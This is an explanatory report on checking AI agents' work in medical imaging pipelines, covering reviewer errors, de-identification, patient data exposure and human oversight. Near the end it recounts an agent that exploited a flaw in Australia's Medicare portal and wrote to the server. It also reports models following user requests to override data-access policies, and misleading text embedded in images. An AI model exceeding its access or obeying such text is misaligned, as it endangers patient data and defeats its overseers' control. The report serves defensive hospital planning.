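A second model adds little as a check if it makes the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random choices. Part of this agreement arises because some wrong options are more plausible than others. But the more accurate two models were, the more their errors agreed, even when they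 came from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models shared errors even with a different type of model built for making decisions.

Different models find partly different errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 items written by a Claude model (code, tutorials and presentation scripts). Two reviews by that model in fresh sessions found 42.7 percent of the errors. One such review plus one by a model from another company found 56.7 percent. This was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A small outside model did no better than the original model reviewing its own work.

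Errors that an agent made and overlooked may be harder to find than planted ones. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked ten models to judge programs that coding agents had submitted as finished, half of them right and half wrong. Seven of the models accepted 77 to 95 percent of the wrong programs. The other three were stricter but rejected 41 to 58 percent of the correct ones. Overall, the models were right 53 percent of the time, barely better than guessing.

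Adding reviewers does not by itself settle whether an agent's work is correct. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), four models judged whether agents had handled customer conversations correctly, and they split evenly on 27 percent of the conversations. The size of the measured difference between two agents depended on whether a tie counted as a pass.

A reviewer is more likely to help if it has evidence that the first agent did not use. The reviewer that An and colleagues designed for organ masks receives voxel spacing, the mask's area and measured intensities along with the picture. It must give the strongest alternative explanation for every suspected error. In label matching, a reviewer could work from the pathology reports instead of the agent's notes.

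The software that runs a reviewer can fail too. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, found that their system had counted a review as complete even if only 1 percent of the material had reached the reviewer. They fixed this and later discovered that the system also accepted verdicts from reviewers that had crashed. A pipeline should therefore record the verdict, which files the reviewer received, and whether the reviewer finished.

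### A reference the agent can't reach

Checking an agent's work against a hidden reference doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the agent's code. In their main experiment, Cuadron and Gupta gave agents 280 chains of 20 successive requests, drawn from 140 software projects, and used hidden tests to check each result. Without feedback, the agents completed an average of 51 percent of the chains. When they received only a message that verification had failed and had one chance to repair the work, they completed 59 percent. But with these repairs, the agents also broke working code in more of the chains.

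Requests that started from code with an undetected mistake failed about twice as often as those that started from clean code. If the agent had repaired the mistake, the next request was no more likely to fail than usual. This is a good reason to check an imaging pipeline after each step instead of only at the end.

In imaging, the reference data used to check an agent's work must not pass through the agent's own conversion or label table, or they will contain the same errors. Clinicians should label a set of scans from the original images and reports, and the finished program should be run on those patients' raw DICOM files. A mirrored mask will then not overlap the reference mask. If voxel spacing was lost, the volumes in millilitres will differ from the reference volumes, and metastases that the agent's table lists as "benign" will appear as missed cancers.

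The size of the reference limits what it can reveal. If an error affects 10 percent of patients, the chance that 30 randomly chosen patients include none of them is

0.9³⁰ = 4 percent.

If an error affects 1 percent of patients, a check of 30 randomly chosen patients has a 74 percent chance of missing it. A hospital would need to check about 300 patients to bring that chance down to 5 percent. Fixed rules don't have this limit, because a program can apply them to every scan.

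Each check against the reference also reveals something about it to the agent. In Cuadron and Gupta's study, telling the agent once which tests had failed helped about as much as three rounds of telling it only that something was wrong. Detailed feedback is therefore useful during development, but the final estimate needs a separate set of patients whose results the agent has never received.

### The cost of false alarms

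Most of the entries blocked in the Charité simulation were harmless. With rules alone, 125 of 196 blocks (64 percent) were unnecessary, and with the model checker added, 404 of 595 (68 percent) were. With rules alone, one rule caused half of the unnecessary blocks by rejecting any status claim that the other rules didn't cover.

A high share of false alarms is partly a matter of arithmetic. If a share p of entries is wrong, and the check blocks a share s of the wrong entries and a share f of the correct ones, the share of blocks that are justified is

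ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

Suppose a check blocks 60 percent of wrong entries and 5 percent of correct ones. If 5 percent of entries are wrong, 39 percent of the blocks are justified. If a better agent gets only 1 percent wrong, that falls to 11 percent, although the check is just as accurate. This may partly explain why only 11 percent of the rules' blocks were justified for Claude Sonnet 5.5, the agent with the fewest serious errors, compared with 73 percent for Gemma. It can't be the only reason, since 62 percent were justified for GPT-6.1-Sol, another of the better agents.

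The 404 unnecessary blocks occurred over 546 episodes. Over that many episodes, a reduction of 6.2 percentage points means about 34 fewer episodes with a high-severity error, or roughly 12 false alarms for each such episode avoided (between 8 and 25 if the true reduction lies within the confidence interval). In the simulation, these blocks did not measurably reduce the number of tasks completed, because the agents could revise their entries. If each block went to a radiologist, reviewing it would take up working time, and people who see mostly false alarms may start to dismiss alarms.

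Occasional false alarms from a check do little damage when an agent handles them. Cuadron and Gupta deliberately rejected some correct programs, and about 98 percent of the unnecessary repairs that followed left the program working. Rejecting one correct program in ten lowered the completion rate by at most 2 percentage points, but rejecting half of them cancelled most of the benefit of checking.

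Letting a reviewer rewrite the work is riskier than having it only report its findings. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model wrote programs for 116 tasks and another corrected them without running them. When Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed GPT-5.5's programs, 26 more tasks passed and 5 that had passed before failed. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude Opus 4.7's programs, 3 more passed and 13 that had passed before failed, so the review made the results worse. A reviewer that only reports its findings can't break a working program, and tests can then show whether a proposed change is an improvement.

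In an imaging pipeline, the time lost to a false alarm also depends on when it comes. A dermatologist needs a few minutes to check a suspicious label table, but retraining a large model can take days. It makes sense to run the rules on geometry, labels and patient overlap before training starts, and to set them strictly enough that they sometimes flag a correct dataset.

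## Agents' access to patient data

Two of the fixed rules for an imaging pipeline need information about patients. To check that no patient is in both the training and test sets, a program must know which scans belong to the same person, and to exclude scans taken after surgery, it must have the dates. Neither rule needs real identities, since both still work if the hospital replaces each patient's number with a neutral code and shifts all of that patient's dates by the same number of days. An agent that works on the original files has access to much more than this, and each extra detail increases the risk of patient data exposure, in which identifiable information reaches a person or system not entitled to it.

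### Where the data can go

Suppose the agent needs the voxel spacing of the kidney scan. The quickest way to find it is to print the whole DICOM header, which also contains the patient's name, birth date and hospital number. The printout becomes part of the next prompt to the language model. If an outside company runs the model, these details have left the hospital, although nobody asked for them and they may never appear in the agent's answer.

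Copies of patient data can also build up inside the hospital. Coding agents commonly save a log of their commands and the results, and some keep notes for later sessions, so patient data from one project can end up in another. The files an agent generates, such as lists of excluded patients and pictures for checking masks, can also expose patient data. File names can identify people too. The de-identification tool in *QICOM* (2026), a program for evaluating image quality, keeps the original file and folder names unless the user chooses otherwise, and warns about this before it writes anything. If a folder name includes a patient's name, any error message that includes the path puts the patient's name in the log.

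In systems of several agents, data can also leak through the messages between agents. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) ran 1,000 invented scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and business. Final outputs leaked sensitive data at a rate of 27.2 percent, and messages between agents at 68.8 percent. The models date from 2024, so current rates may differ, but an audit of only the final output of a system like AMID would still miss any leaks in the messages between its agents.

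### Fetching more than the task needs

Agents often collect personal data they don't need. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on 1,182 synthetic tasks that involved no attacker and could be completed with a narrow request. In the paper's example, a task calls for a single vital sign, but the agent also retrieves the patient's national ID and home address. Agents took unneeded data in 7 to 52 percent of cases, depending on the model. Those that completed more tasks tended to take more unneeded data, but GPT-5.1 completed almost as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4 and took unneeded data in 21 percent of cases, compared with Claude Sonnet 4's 52 percent. Adding privacy instructions to the prompt prevented only a small part of this collection.

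Newer models can be much better at avoiding patient identifiers they don't need. *Accessed, never disclosed* (Lee, Banerjee and Lee, 2026) gave five models clinical questions that required no identifiers, and a tool that returned identifiers. Each request was worded in seven ways, most of which pressed the model to use the tool. Without stated limits on its use, Claude Opus 4.8 never used the tool, GPT-5.5 used it in 20.9 percent of trials, and the other three models used it in 14 to 97 percent. Under the strictest written policy, GPT-5.5 never used it, and the other three models' rates fell to between 1 and 7 percent.

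The remaining tool use occurred when users told the model to override the policy or claimed to have approval. With any written limit in force, the three weaker models used the tool in about 1 percent of trials or less when the user simply asked the question. A written limit therefore seems to work well for ordinary requests but poorly when users try to get around it.

Under the strictest policy, 48 to 93 percent of the three models' unnecessary lookups did not appear in the final answer. A hospital would have to read the access log to find those lookups.

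In *AgentCIScope* (2026), agents broke rules on health data less often than broad rules on personal information, which is somewhat reassuring. However, a model may not classify a patient's name in a folder path as health data.

### Identifiers in the header, the picture and the face

*Medical Image De-Identification Benchmark Challenge* (Pei, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) describes several places where a DICOM file can hold identifiers. Identifiers are easy to find in fields such as the patient's name and birth date. They are harder to find in free-text fields, since a technologist may have typed a phone number into the study description. Scanner manufacturers also add private fields, whose contents the DICOM standard doesn't define.

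Some machines, especially ultrasound scanners, write the patient's name into the image itself, and deleting header fields does not remove this burned-in text. Truong, Baltruschat and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring AI-Based System Design for Pixel-Level Protected Health Information Detection*, point out that covering all text in an image also removes measurements and position markers. Rules that remove only text in particular formats keep these, but may fail on another hospital's layout or in another language.

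A head scan can identify a patient even without any text. CT and MRI record the surface of the skin, so software can turn the scan into a three-dimensional face that someone could compare with photographs. Defacing removes the voxels of the face, and skull-stripping removes everything except the brain. *From Redaction to Restoration* (2026) mentions an existing de-identification system that includes both. However, a defaced scan is of little use for a model of the jaw or sinuses, and a skull-stripped scan is of no use for a model of skull fractures.

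Converting DICOM to NIfTI drops most header fields, so the result can look anonymous, but burned-in text and faces remain because they are in the voxels.

### How much automatic de-identification misses

The broadest public test is MIDI-B, a 2024 challenge run by the US National Cancer Institute and partners. The organisers put made-up identifiers into real, already anonymous scans, so they knew where every identifier was. Ten teams processed 29,660 files from 322 patients, and Pei and colleagues scored each team on the share of 581,265 required actions it got right. The table shows five of the teams. Partly removed text counts as missed.

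| Team | Overall score | Identifying header text missed (of 5,816) | Burned-in text missed (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (winner) | 99.93% | 142 (2.4%) | 11 |
| 6 | 99.92% | 326 (5.6%) | 0 |
| 5 | 99.91% | 103 (1.8%) | 0 |
| 8 | 99.68% | 1,338 (23.0%) | 0 |
| 7 | 97.91% | 245 (4.2%) | 8 |

The overall score is a poor measure of privacy protection, because about 85 percent of the actions consisted of leaving harmless information intact. A program that left all identifying header text and burned-in text in place but did everything else perfectly would have scored 99.0 percent. The team with the lowest score missed less header text than seven of the other nine teams. Pei and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and also report scores that weight each type of action equally, which put Team 5 first. They caution that 15 cases are too few to judge how well a program handles burned-in text.

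Even Team 5's 103 misses could have left identifying text in the files of about a third of the 322 patients, if each miss concerned a different patient. The true number is probably lower, since misses tend to cluster. Pei and colleagues describe one failure in which a program deleted the medical word from "ROUTINE for MASS for 311-25-3722" but left the number, which has the format of a US social security number.

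Team 5 came from the German Cancer Research Center. *A Hybrid AI-based and Rule-based Approach to DICOM De-identification* (Haghiri et al., 2025) describes its method, which combines fixed rules with a small language model and a program that reads text in images. Most of the other teams relied on rules and keywords. Several had to adjust these to the challenge data, so their methods may do worse on files from an unfamiliar hospital.

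Larger language models are good at recognising burned-in identifiers. In *Towards Selection of Large Multimodal Models as Engines*, Truong, Jimenez Perez and colleagues (2025) tested three models on 550 images based on the MIDI-B data, with many more pieces of text added. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which run on their makers' servers, missed 1 to 2 percent of the identifiers. Qwen2.5-VL 7B, which ran on a single local GPU, missed 14 to 16 percent. The gap was smaller on images with less text, where GPT-4o and Gemini missed roughly 1 to 3 percent and Qwen missed roughly 5 to 6 percent.

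To use the more accurate models, the hospital has to send out images that still have patients' names on them. All three models are now old, and a newer local model would probably miss less, but these figures are the clearest available measure of how much accuracy a hospital can lose by keeping images in the building.

### Ways to limit exposure

The simplest protection is to run the language model on the hospital's own computers, so that prompts never leave the hospital. Local models are usually somewhat less capable, as the NIBench results on brain scans showed, and they require hardware and staff. Tzanis and colleagues note that connecting a smaller local model to reference documents can help it compete with larger ones. Running the model locally doesn't stop hospital staff from reading logs they shouldn't see, or protect patient data in files that someone later shares.

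Another design still uses an outside model but doesn't send it the images. In *Agentic Large Language Models for Training-Free Neuro-Radiological Image Analysis*, all the imaging tools run locally, and the model receives only text and pointers to the scans, such as a reference to a tumour mask. It can request the tumour's volume, for example, and receive a number. This makes the agent less flexible, since it can't inspect a strange-looking scan itself. The text also needs checking, because a tool could reveal a patient's identity to the model by returning a full header or a file name that contains the patient's name.

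FedAgentBench extends this idea to several hospitals, whose agents exchange only settings, file paths and status signals. An agent works out how to match labels, then local programs apply the matches and train the model. The agents depend on tools that someone has to install and maintain at every hospital. Saha and colleagues write that the agents never handle patient data, but the language models ran through outside companies' services, so those companies would see any patient's name in a file path. Updates to the shared model also leave the hospital, and because they are calculated from patients' images, they may carry some information about the patients.

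Isolated computing puts the agent in an environment with no access to the internet or to other hospital systems, so if the agent prints a patient's name, the name stays in that environment. But the agent can't download software, pretrained networks or documentation, so someone has to supply them beforehand. An agent that uses an outside model also needs at least one open connection, and everything the agent reads can pass through that connection. Keeping many such environments consistent takes work. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes agents in use at a healthcare company, found that security settings differed from one machine to the next.

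Least privilege means giving each agent only the permissions its task requires. In *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology*, Ngo, Tian and colleagues (2026) suggest making tools read-only, restricting them to one patient at a time, logging every use, and requiring a person's approval before any change to a record. They argue that the possible harm grows with the scope of a tool's permissions. In an imaging pipeline, the conversion agent could have a tool that returns spacing, orientation and slice position but no names. This is more reliable than asking the agent not to look at names, because the tool doesn't read them and so can't return them.

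The main drawback of tight permissions is that they can block necessary work. In the study by Lee, Banerjee and Lee, one written policy led Claude Opus 4.8 to skip 15.4 percent of the lookups that its tasks required. A check before each lookup was more precise. When Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the lookups that DeepSeek V4 Pro proposed, it allowed no unnecessary ones and blocked 0.6 percent of the necessary ones. A simple rule based on the type of task made no mistakes. Both results are best cases, since the checks used the same definition of "necessary" as the scoring. Still, the steps of an imaging pipeline are known in advance, so a hospital could write a rule based on task type fairly easily.

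### Damage to the source files

An agent that can write to the original files can ruin them. For example, its script might subtract 1024 from every pixel value in a folder of CT scans, overwrite each original with the result, and crash halfway through the folder. If the agent fixes the bug and runs the script again, half of the scans will have 1024 subtracted twice. If there is no other copy, the hospital has to work out which scans were changed twice.

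Deleting files is even riskier. The cleaning agent in FedAgentBench removes files that aren't images, such as .txt and .csv files. That is right for the stray files in the simulation, but in a hospital's folder, a .csv file may be the only record of which scans belong to which patient.

A hospital can protect its source files by giving the agent a read-only copy and a separate folder for its results. This mostly requires extra storage. The hospital can also calculate a checksum, a short code that changes if any part of a file does, for every source file and compare the codes when the agent has finished. A read-only copy does not protect the agent's own output or keep patient data confidential, because the agent can still read every name.

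De-identification can also damage images. In MIDI-B, six of the ten teams altered some images they should have left unchanged, and one program covered part of the anatomy. *From Redaction to Restoration* describes a method that fills in the area behind removed text with generated tissue. The result looks natural, but a model trained on it learns partly from anatomy that no scanner recorded, so the pipeline should log which areas are artificial.

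### Text that an agent takes as an instruction

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of input, so it may act on a sentence in a clinical note, a header field or an image as if the user had written it. The sentence could be there by accident or because someone wanted to mislead the agent.

In *OCR-mediated modality dominance in vision-language models*, Akbasli, Ozturk and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly text inside an image can affect a model. Ten models looked for tumours in 600 brain MRI studies. Without added text, they correctly cleared a median of 59 percent of the healthy scans. When the images contained the text of a radiology report, every model called every healthy scan abnormal. Text that people couldn't see led to a median false alarm rate of 84 percent. A warning in the prompt lowered this to 67 percent, but three models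 still raised a false alarm on every healthy scan.

None of these models was approved for diagnosis, and they performed poorly even on unaltered images. The added text was a false report, not a command, so the study tests whether models rely on false information more than whether they follow inserted instructions. Coding agents rarely interpret scan images directly, but they do read the notes, headers and file names in a folder, and false text in these could mislead them in the same way.

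Warnings in the prompt help only partly, so it is safer to limit what a misled agent can do. An agent with no outside connection and a read-only copy of the data can't send patient data out or delete the source, though it could still write a wrong label table. Removing text burned into the images before the agent starts would help protect patient privacy and reduce the agent's exposure to misleading text.

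### The Medicare portal breach

The best-documented case of an agent entering a health system without permission comes from outside imaging. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, as Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported in November. The government did not learn of the breach until September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but described its direct implications as "minor".

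Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the breach using documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. It then found a flaw in the Medicare statistics portal and used it to read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtain a list of files, and create a small test file on the server. OpenAI's own review found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or passwords, or that it had deleted anything.

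The breach shows that an agent with an ordinary research task can bypass an access limit without being asked to, and can write to a system it was only supposed to read from. The breach is not known to have exposed patient data, and a single incident found in a review of "billions" of runs cannot be used to estimate how often a hospital's agent would do the same.

The delay is just as relevant to hospitals. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, almost two months after it happened, but didn't email the Australian agency until 10 September. The agency noticed the email the next day. Logs made it possible to reconstruct what the AI agent had done, but they did not stop it. Unlike an agent that researches medical spending, one that converts scans mostly doesn't need the web, so a hospital can block its outside connections with little effect on its work.

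## What human review catches and misses

Cutting off an agent's outside connections protects patient data, but the agent can still match labels wrongly or put the same patient in both the training and test sets. Automatic checks find some of these errors, and hospitals usually expect a person to find the rest. How many the person finds depends heavily on when they look and what the agent shows them.

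### Four ways to supervise an agent

Under the strictest form of oversight, the agent stops before every command and waits for a person to approve it. This can prevent irreversible damage, such as deleting the only file that links scans to patients. But an agent may run hundreds of commands in one project, and reviewers approve each one before they can see its output, such as a set of resampled masks.

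A person can approve the agent's work in stages. The agent completes a step such as conversion, shows the result and waits for approval, as in Moris and Orlando's workflow. The reviewer judges the result of each step, and any error they notice doesn't carry into later steps.

Reviewers can save time by checking only a small sample of the scans or masks after the agent has finished, but they can easily miss rare errors. In the loosest arrangement, they step in only when an automatic check or the agent itself raises an alarm. This offers no protection against failures that raise no alarm.

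Many systems mix these forms. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds intermediate ones, such as reviewing the agent's plan before it starts, changing a proposed action, or redirecting the agent midway. It also cites Anthropic's measurements of how people use its agents, in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often. These users seem to switch from approving each action to monitoring the agent as it works, though it is unclear whether they catch more errors that way.

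### What each reviewer needs to see

No single specialist can recognise every kind of error in an imaging pipeline. A data engineer may not notice that a table lists "melanoma metastasis" as benign, and few radiologists would spot a line of code that splits the data by image instead of by patient.

| Step | Error | Who could recognise it | What they need to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion | Mirrored scan, lost voxel spacing | Radiologist, data engineer | The converted scan beside the original in the hospital's viewer, with sides marked and volumes in millilitres |
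| Cleaning | Removal of the sickest patients | Radiologist, statistician | The excluded scans with reasons, and a comparison of excluded and included patients |
| Label matching | A cancer listed as benign | Specialist in the disease | The label table with image counts and a few images per row |
| Splitting | One patient in two sets, scans from after surgery | Data engineer, statistician | Coded patient lists for each set, with scan dates |
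| Training | A shortcut, or wrong probabilities | Statistician, radiologist | Scores for each hospital, predicted against observed risk, and the worst masks |
| Testing | The best of 30 test scores reported as if it were the only one | Statistician | A list of all runs and every use of the test set |

Reviewers often check masks on an overlay, which is the scan with the mask drawn on top. If the agent has mirrored both the scan and the mask, an overlay made from the converted files still looks fine, so a radiologist has to compare it with the original scan to catch the error.

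A reviewer also needs to know what the agent tried and discarded. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents with opposing viewpoints analysed the same four datasets and reached opposing conclusions. Reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics made 120 judgements of 40 of these analyses, without knowing that agents had written them. They judged analyses from both sides to be free of major errors. A statistician who sees only one finished analysis can confirm that its method is reasonable, but not that the agent chose the method before seeing the results.

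### How many scans to open

If an agent has converted 10,000 scans and 1 percent of them are wrong, there are 100 bad scans to find. A reviewer who opens 50 at random has a chance of

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39.5 percent

of seeing at least one. In about six out of ten such reviews, the reviewer sees 50 good scans and has no reason to object. A clean sample of 50 is therefore weak evidence. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, it is compatible with an error rate of up to 5.8 percent, or 580 bad scans.

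This calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every bad scan they open, but people miss errors even in their own field. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* cites a test in which researchers planted errors in 200 radiology reports. Senior radiologists found 89.3 percent of the errors, and less senior doctors found 80.0 percent. If a reviewer recognises 80 percent of bad scans, the chance of catching one among 50 falls to 33 percent.

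Choosing more carefully which scans to review helps a great deal, because conversion errors tend to cluster. The same code handles similar files in the same way, so a mistake often affects many scans from one source, as with the misaligned diffusion scans in the infant cohort that NeuroPilot processed. Suppose a hospital has ten scanners and 10,000 scans, and all 100 bad scans come from one scanner that supplied 500. One in five of that scanner's scans is wrong, compared with one in 100 overall.

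| How the reviewer chooses | Scans opened | Chance of opening at least one bad scan |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all scans | 50 | 39.5% |
| Five from each scanner | 50 | 67.2% |
| At random from the faulty scanner, after a check has flagged it | 10 | 89.3% |
| At random from all scans | 300 | 95.1% |

Taking five scans from each scanner adds no review work. If the errors are spread evenly over all ten scanners, the reviewer's chance of finding at least one is still about 39.5 percent, the same as with random sampling.

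Reviewing only flagged scans is riskier than also checking some at random. If the flags are unrelated to the error, the reviewer may look at 50 scans and miss it. On some datasets, the flags from the agent that reviewed aorta labels in *Taurus* were little better than chance. It makes sense to spend most of the review time on flagged scans and unusual sources, and the rest on randomly chosen scans. The random scans are also the simplest basis for estimating the overall error rate.

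### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Opening a bad scan doesn't help if the reviewer trusts the agent more than the image. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when evidence in front of them contradicts it. Nearly all the research on automation bias in imaging concerns diagnostic suggestions.

In the best-known experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at all levels of experience rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong,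 accuracy fell to 19.8 percent for inexperienced radiologists, 24.8 percent for the moderately experienced and 45.5 percent for the very experienced.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem in practice. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that the AI was simulated, that it erred far more often than systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. The experiment also compared readings made with wrong suggestions to readings made with correct ones, not to unaided readings, so some of the gap may be due to correct suggestions helping readers.

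*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested a real AI product with ten British breast screening readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases without AI and again with it six weeks later. In the 14 cases where the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 to 39 percent. In the 14 healthy cases where it raised a false alarm, their specificity rose from 21 to 39 percent, so they didn't simply follow the AI. But every reader did the unaided round first. If they had become more reluctant to call women back in the second round, that would also have lowered sensitivity and raised specificity, so the AI's failure to flag cancers may not explain the whole drop in sensitivity.

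A 2026 study by Filippo Pesapane's group in Milan, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, tested whether AI misleads radiologists less if they assess the images before seeing its suggestions. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers shifted 30 percent of the AI's suggestions by one category. When readers saw the suggestion first, they followed the wrong ones in 36.1 percent of cases. When they made their own assessment first, they changed a correct answer to the wrong one nearly as often, in 33.9 percent. Both figures fell to about 17 percent when readers also saw heatmaps of the areas that influenced the AI, but the heatmap session came last, so practice may account for part of the improvement.

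False AI findings often, but not always, sway experienced readers less than inexperienced ones. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, gave nine radiologists 20 scans of brain arteries, half of which came with a false AI finding. Inexperienced readers were certain that 63 percent of the falsely marked spots were normal when they read without AI, and 23 percent when they read with it. For very experienced readers, the figure was 63 percent both with and without AI.

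*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among 20 radiology residents, who worked from written case descriptions instead of images. When the AI's risk estimate was wrong, early-stage residents chose the right next step in 45.3 percent of cases, down from 77.3 percent. The rate for advanced residents fell only from 90.7 to 89.3 percent.

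Training in AI may not be enough to keep people from being misled by its mistakes. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received some wrong suggestions reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered ones. Because every doctor had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the training reduced the effect.

AI can still improve people's performance overall. In the aneurysm study, inexperienced readers found every aneurysm with AI and 69 percent without it. In a Swedish screening trial of more than 100,000 women, also covered by Sánchez, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44 percent.

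### People checking a coding agent's work

A radiologist who doubts a suggestion can look at the mammogram again. Someone who approves an agent's converter often has only the code and the agent's summary, which may not show that a scan has been mirrored. But a code reviewer can run tests, which a radiologist can't do on a diagnosis. The error rates from mammography therefore don't apply to reviewing an agent's code, although code reviewers probably share the tendency to accept plausible work.

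The most direct evidence comes from a programming study, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), in which 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed the supplied checks, and in two it passed them but contained a defect. Participants were told that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

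They fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39 percent). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Most had made some effort to check:

| How far the participant got | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required check | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
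| Fixed it | 26 |

Two more participants fixed the defect by reading and editing the code. The largest drop is between the first two rows. Many people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code, which was unlikely to reveal anything. In one task, the agent's billing program ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed this, because the balance should have been zero. A similar test in imaging is to confirm that a tumour known to be on the left is still on the left after conversion, which is a more specific check than seeing that the scan looks like a brain.

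Reviewers may also relax after a single good result. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the evidence is weak.

The programs were short, the stakes were low, and the researchers had planted the defects. Reviewers fixed from 8 to 75 percent of the defects, depending on the task, so 39 percent isn't a general rate. Hospital reviewers might be more careful because patients are involved, but they would also have far more code to read.

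A clearer display doesn't necessarily make reviewers more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied people who supervised a web-browsing agent. One participant believed a log entry that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, although the cart held two. The researchers then built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, it helped them find errors faster, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. A reviewer of imaging data should therefore look at the scans and tables before reading the agent's account of how it made them.

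People can also miss errors in data analyses that a second agent finds. In *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026), an AI reviewer noticed problems that the human reviewers had not raised: code that ran normally but computed the wrong quantity, data loaded in reverse chronological order, and observations dropped without warning. Many of the errors could be found only by reading or running the code, a task that suits an agent better than a busy person.

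Hospitals can measure how well their own reviewers do. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then counting how often a correct first decision became a wrong final one. For data work, a hospital could plant a few mirrored scans or wrong labels in a copy of the dataset and count how many the reviewer finds. Telling reviewers how they did may also help them find more errors. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, the share of silent defects that participants fixed rose from 28 to 51 percent after they saw how their first three solutions had done, though practice may explain some of the increase.

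### Approving every step or only the risky ones

Some experts want a person to approve everything consequential that an agent does. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) divides medical language models into four levels. At L0 a model explains, at L1 it reorganises information, and at L2 it gives advice about a patient. At L3 an agent plans and uses tools, but it may only prepare actions, and a clinician must review each one independently before it takes effect. Hatim Abdulhussein, a health innovation executive, similarly told a 2026 Royal College of Radiologists conference that "every agent should be paired with a human", AuntMinnieEurope reported.

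One reason for human review is that someone has to answer for the result. Another is that errors spread. Kantor (2026), in *Agentic artificial intelligence in medicine and biomedical research*, describes how an agent can act on its own mistake, call further tools and produce a chain of analyses that even a careful user can't reconstruct. A reviewer who stops the agent at the first wrong step prevents the errors that would follow from it.

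The opposing view is that people can't keep paying attention to so many requests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who must keep approving prompts stop reading them closely. If an agent asks for permission 400 times and only four requests matter, a supervisor who spends 15 seconds on each will need 100 minutes, and may be clicking without reading by the end. On this view, people should review the riskiest steps and let the agent do the rest alone.

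Kantor doubts that a token human in the loop achieves much, because an agent's output can be the product of thousands of model calls that the user never sees. He thinks supervision means governing the workflow rather than inspecting an answer. His paper is a short primer without new data. Ye and colleagues expect future systems to carry out low-risk steps that people have approved in advance, and they name over-reliance and alert fatigue as unsolved problems at L3.

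The disagreement is largely about whether people can identify risky steps in advance. An agent's autonomy level is a poor guide to risk. The Aachen prototype rewrites its code up to 30 times without human approval, which is more freedom than autonomy level L3 allows, but it can't order a test or change a patient's record. Abdulhussein's team therefore considers 12 further dimensions of risk, including an agent's reach, lifespan and access to data.

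For an imaging pipeline, the two positions lead to similar advice on most steps. An agent should need permission every time it deletes source files or sends data out of the hospital, and these requests should be rare enough that reviewers can consider each one carefully. A person should also sign off on the label table, the exclusions and the split, because each is short and a mistake in it affects every later step. The positions still differ on ordinary code, such as a routine that resizes scans or merges two tables, which seems harmless but can fail silently.

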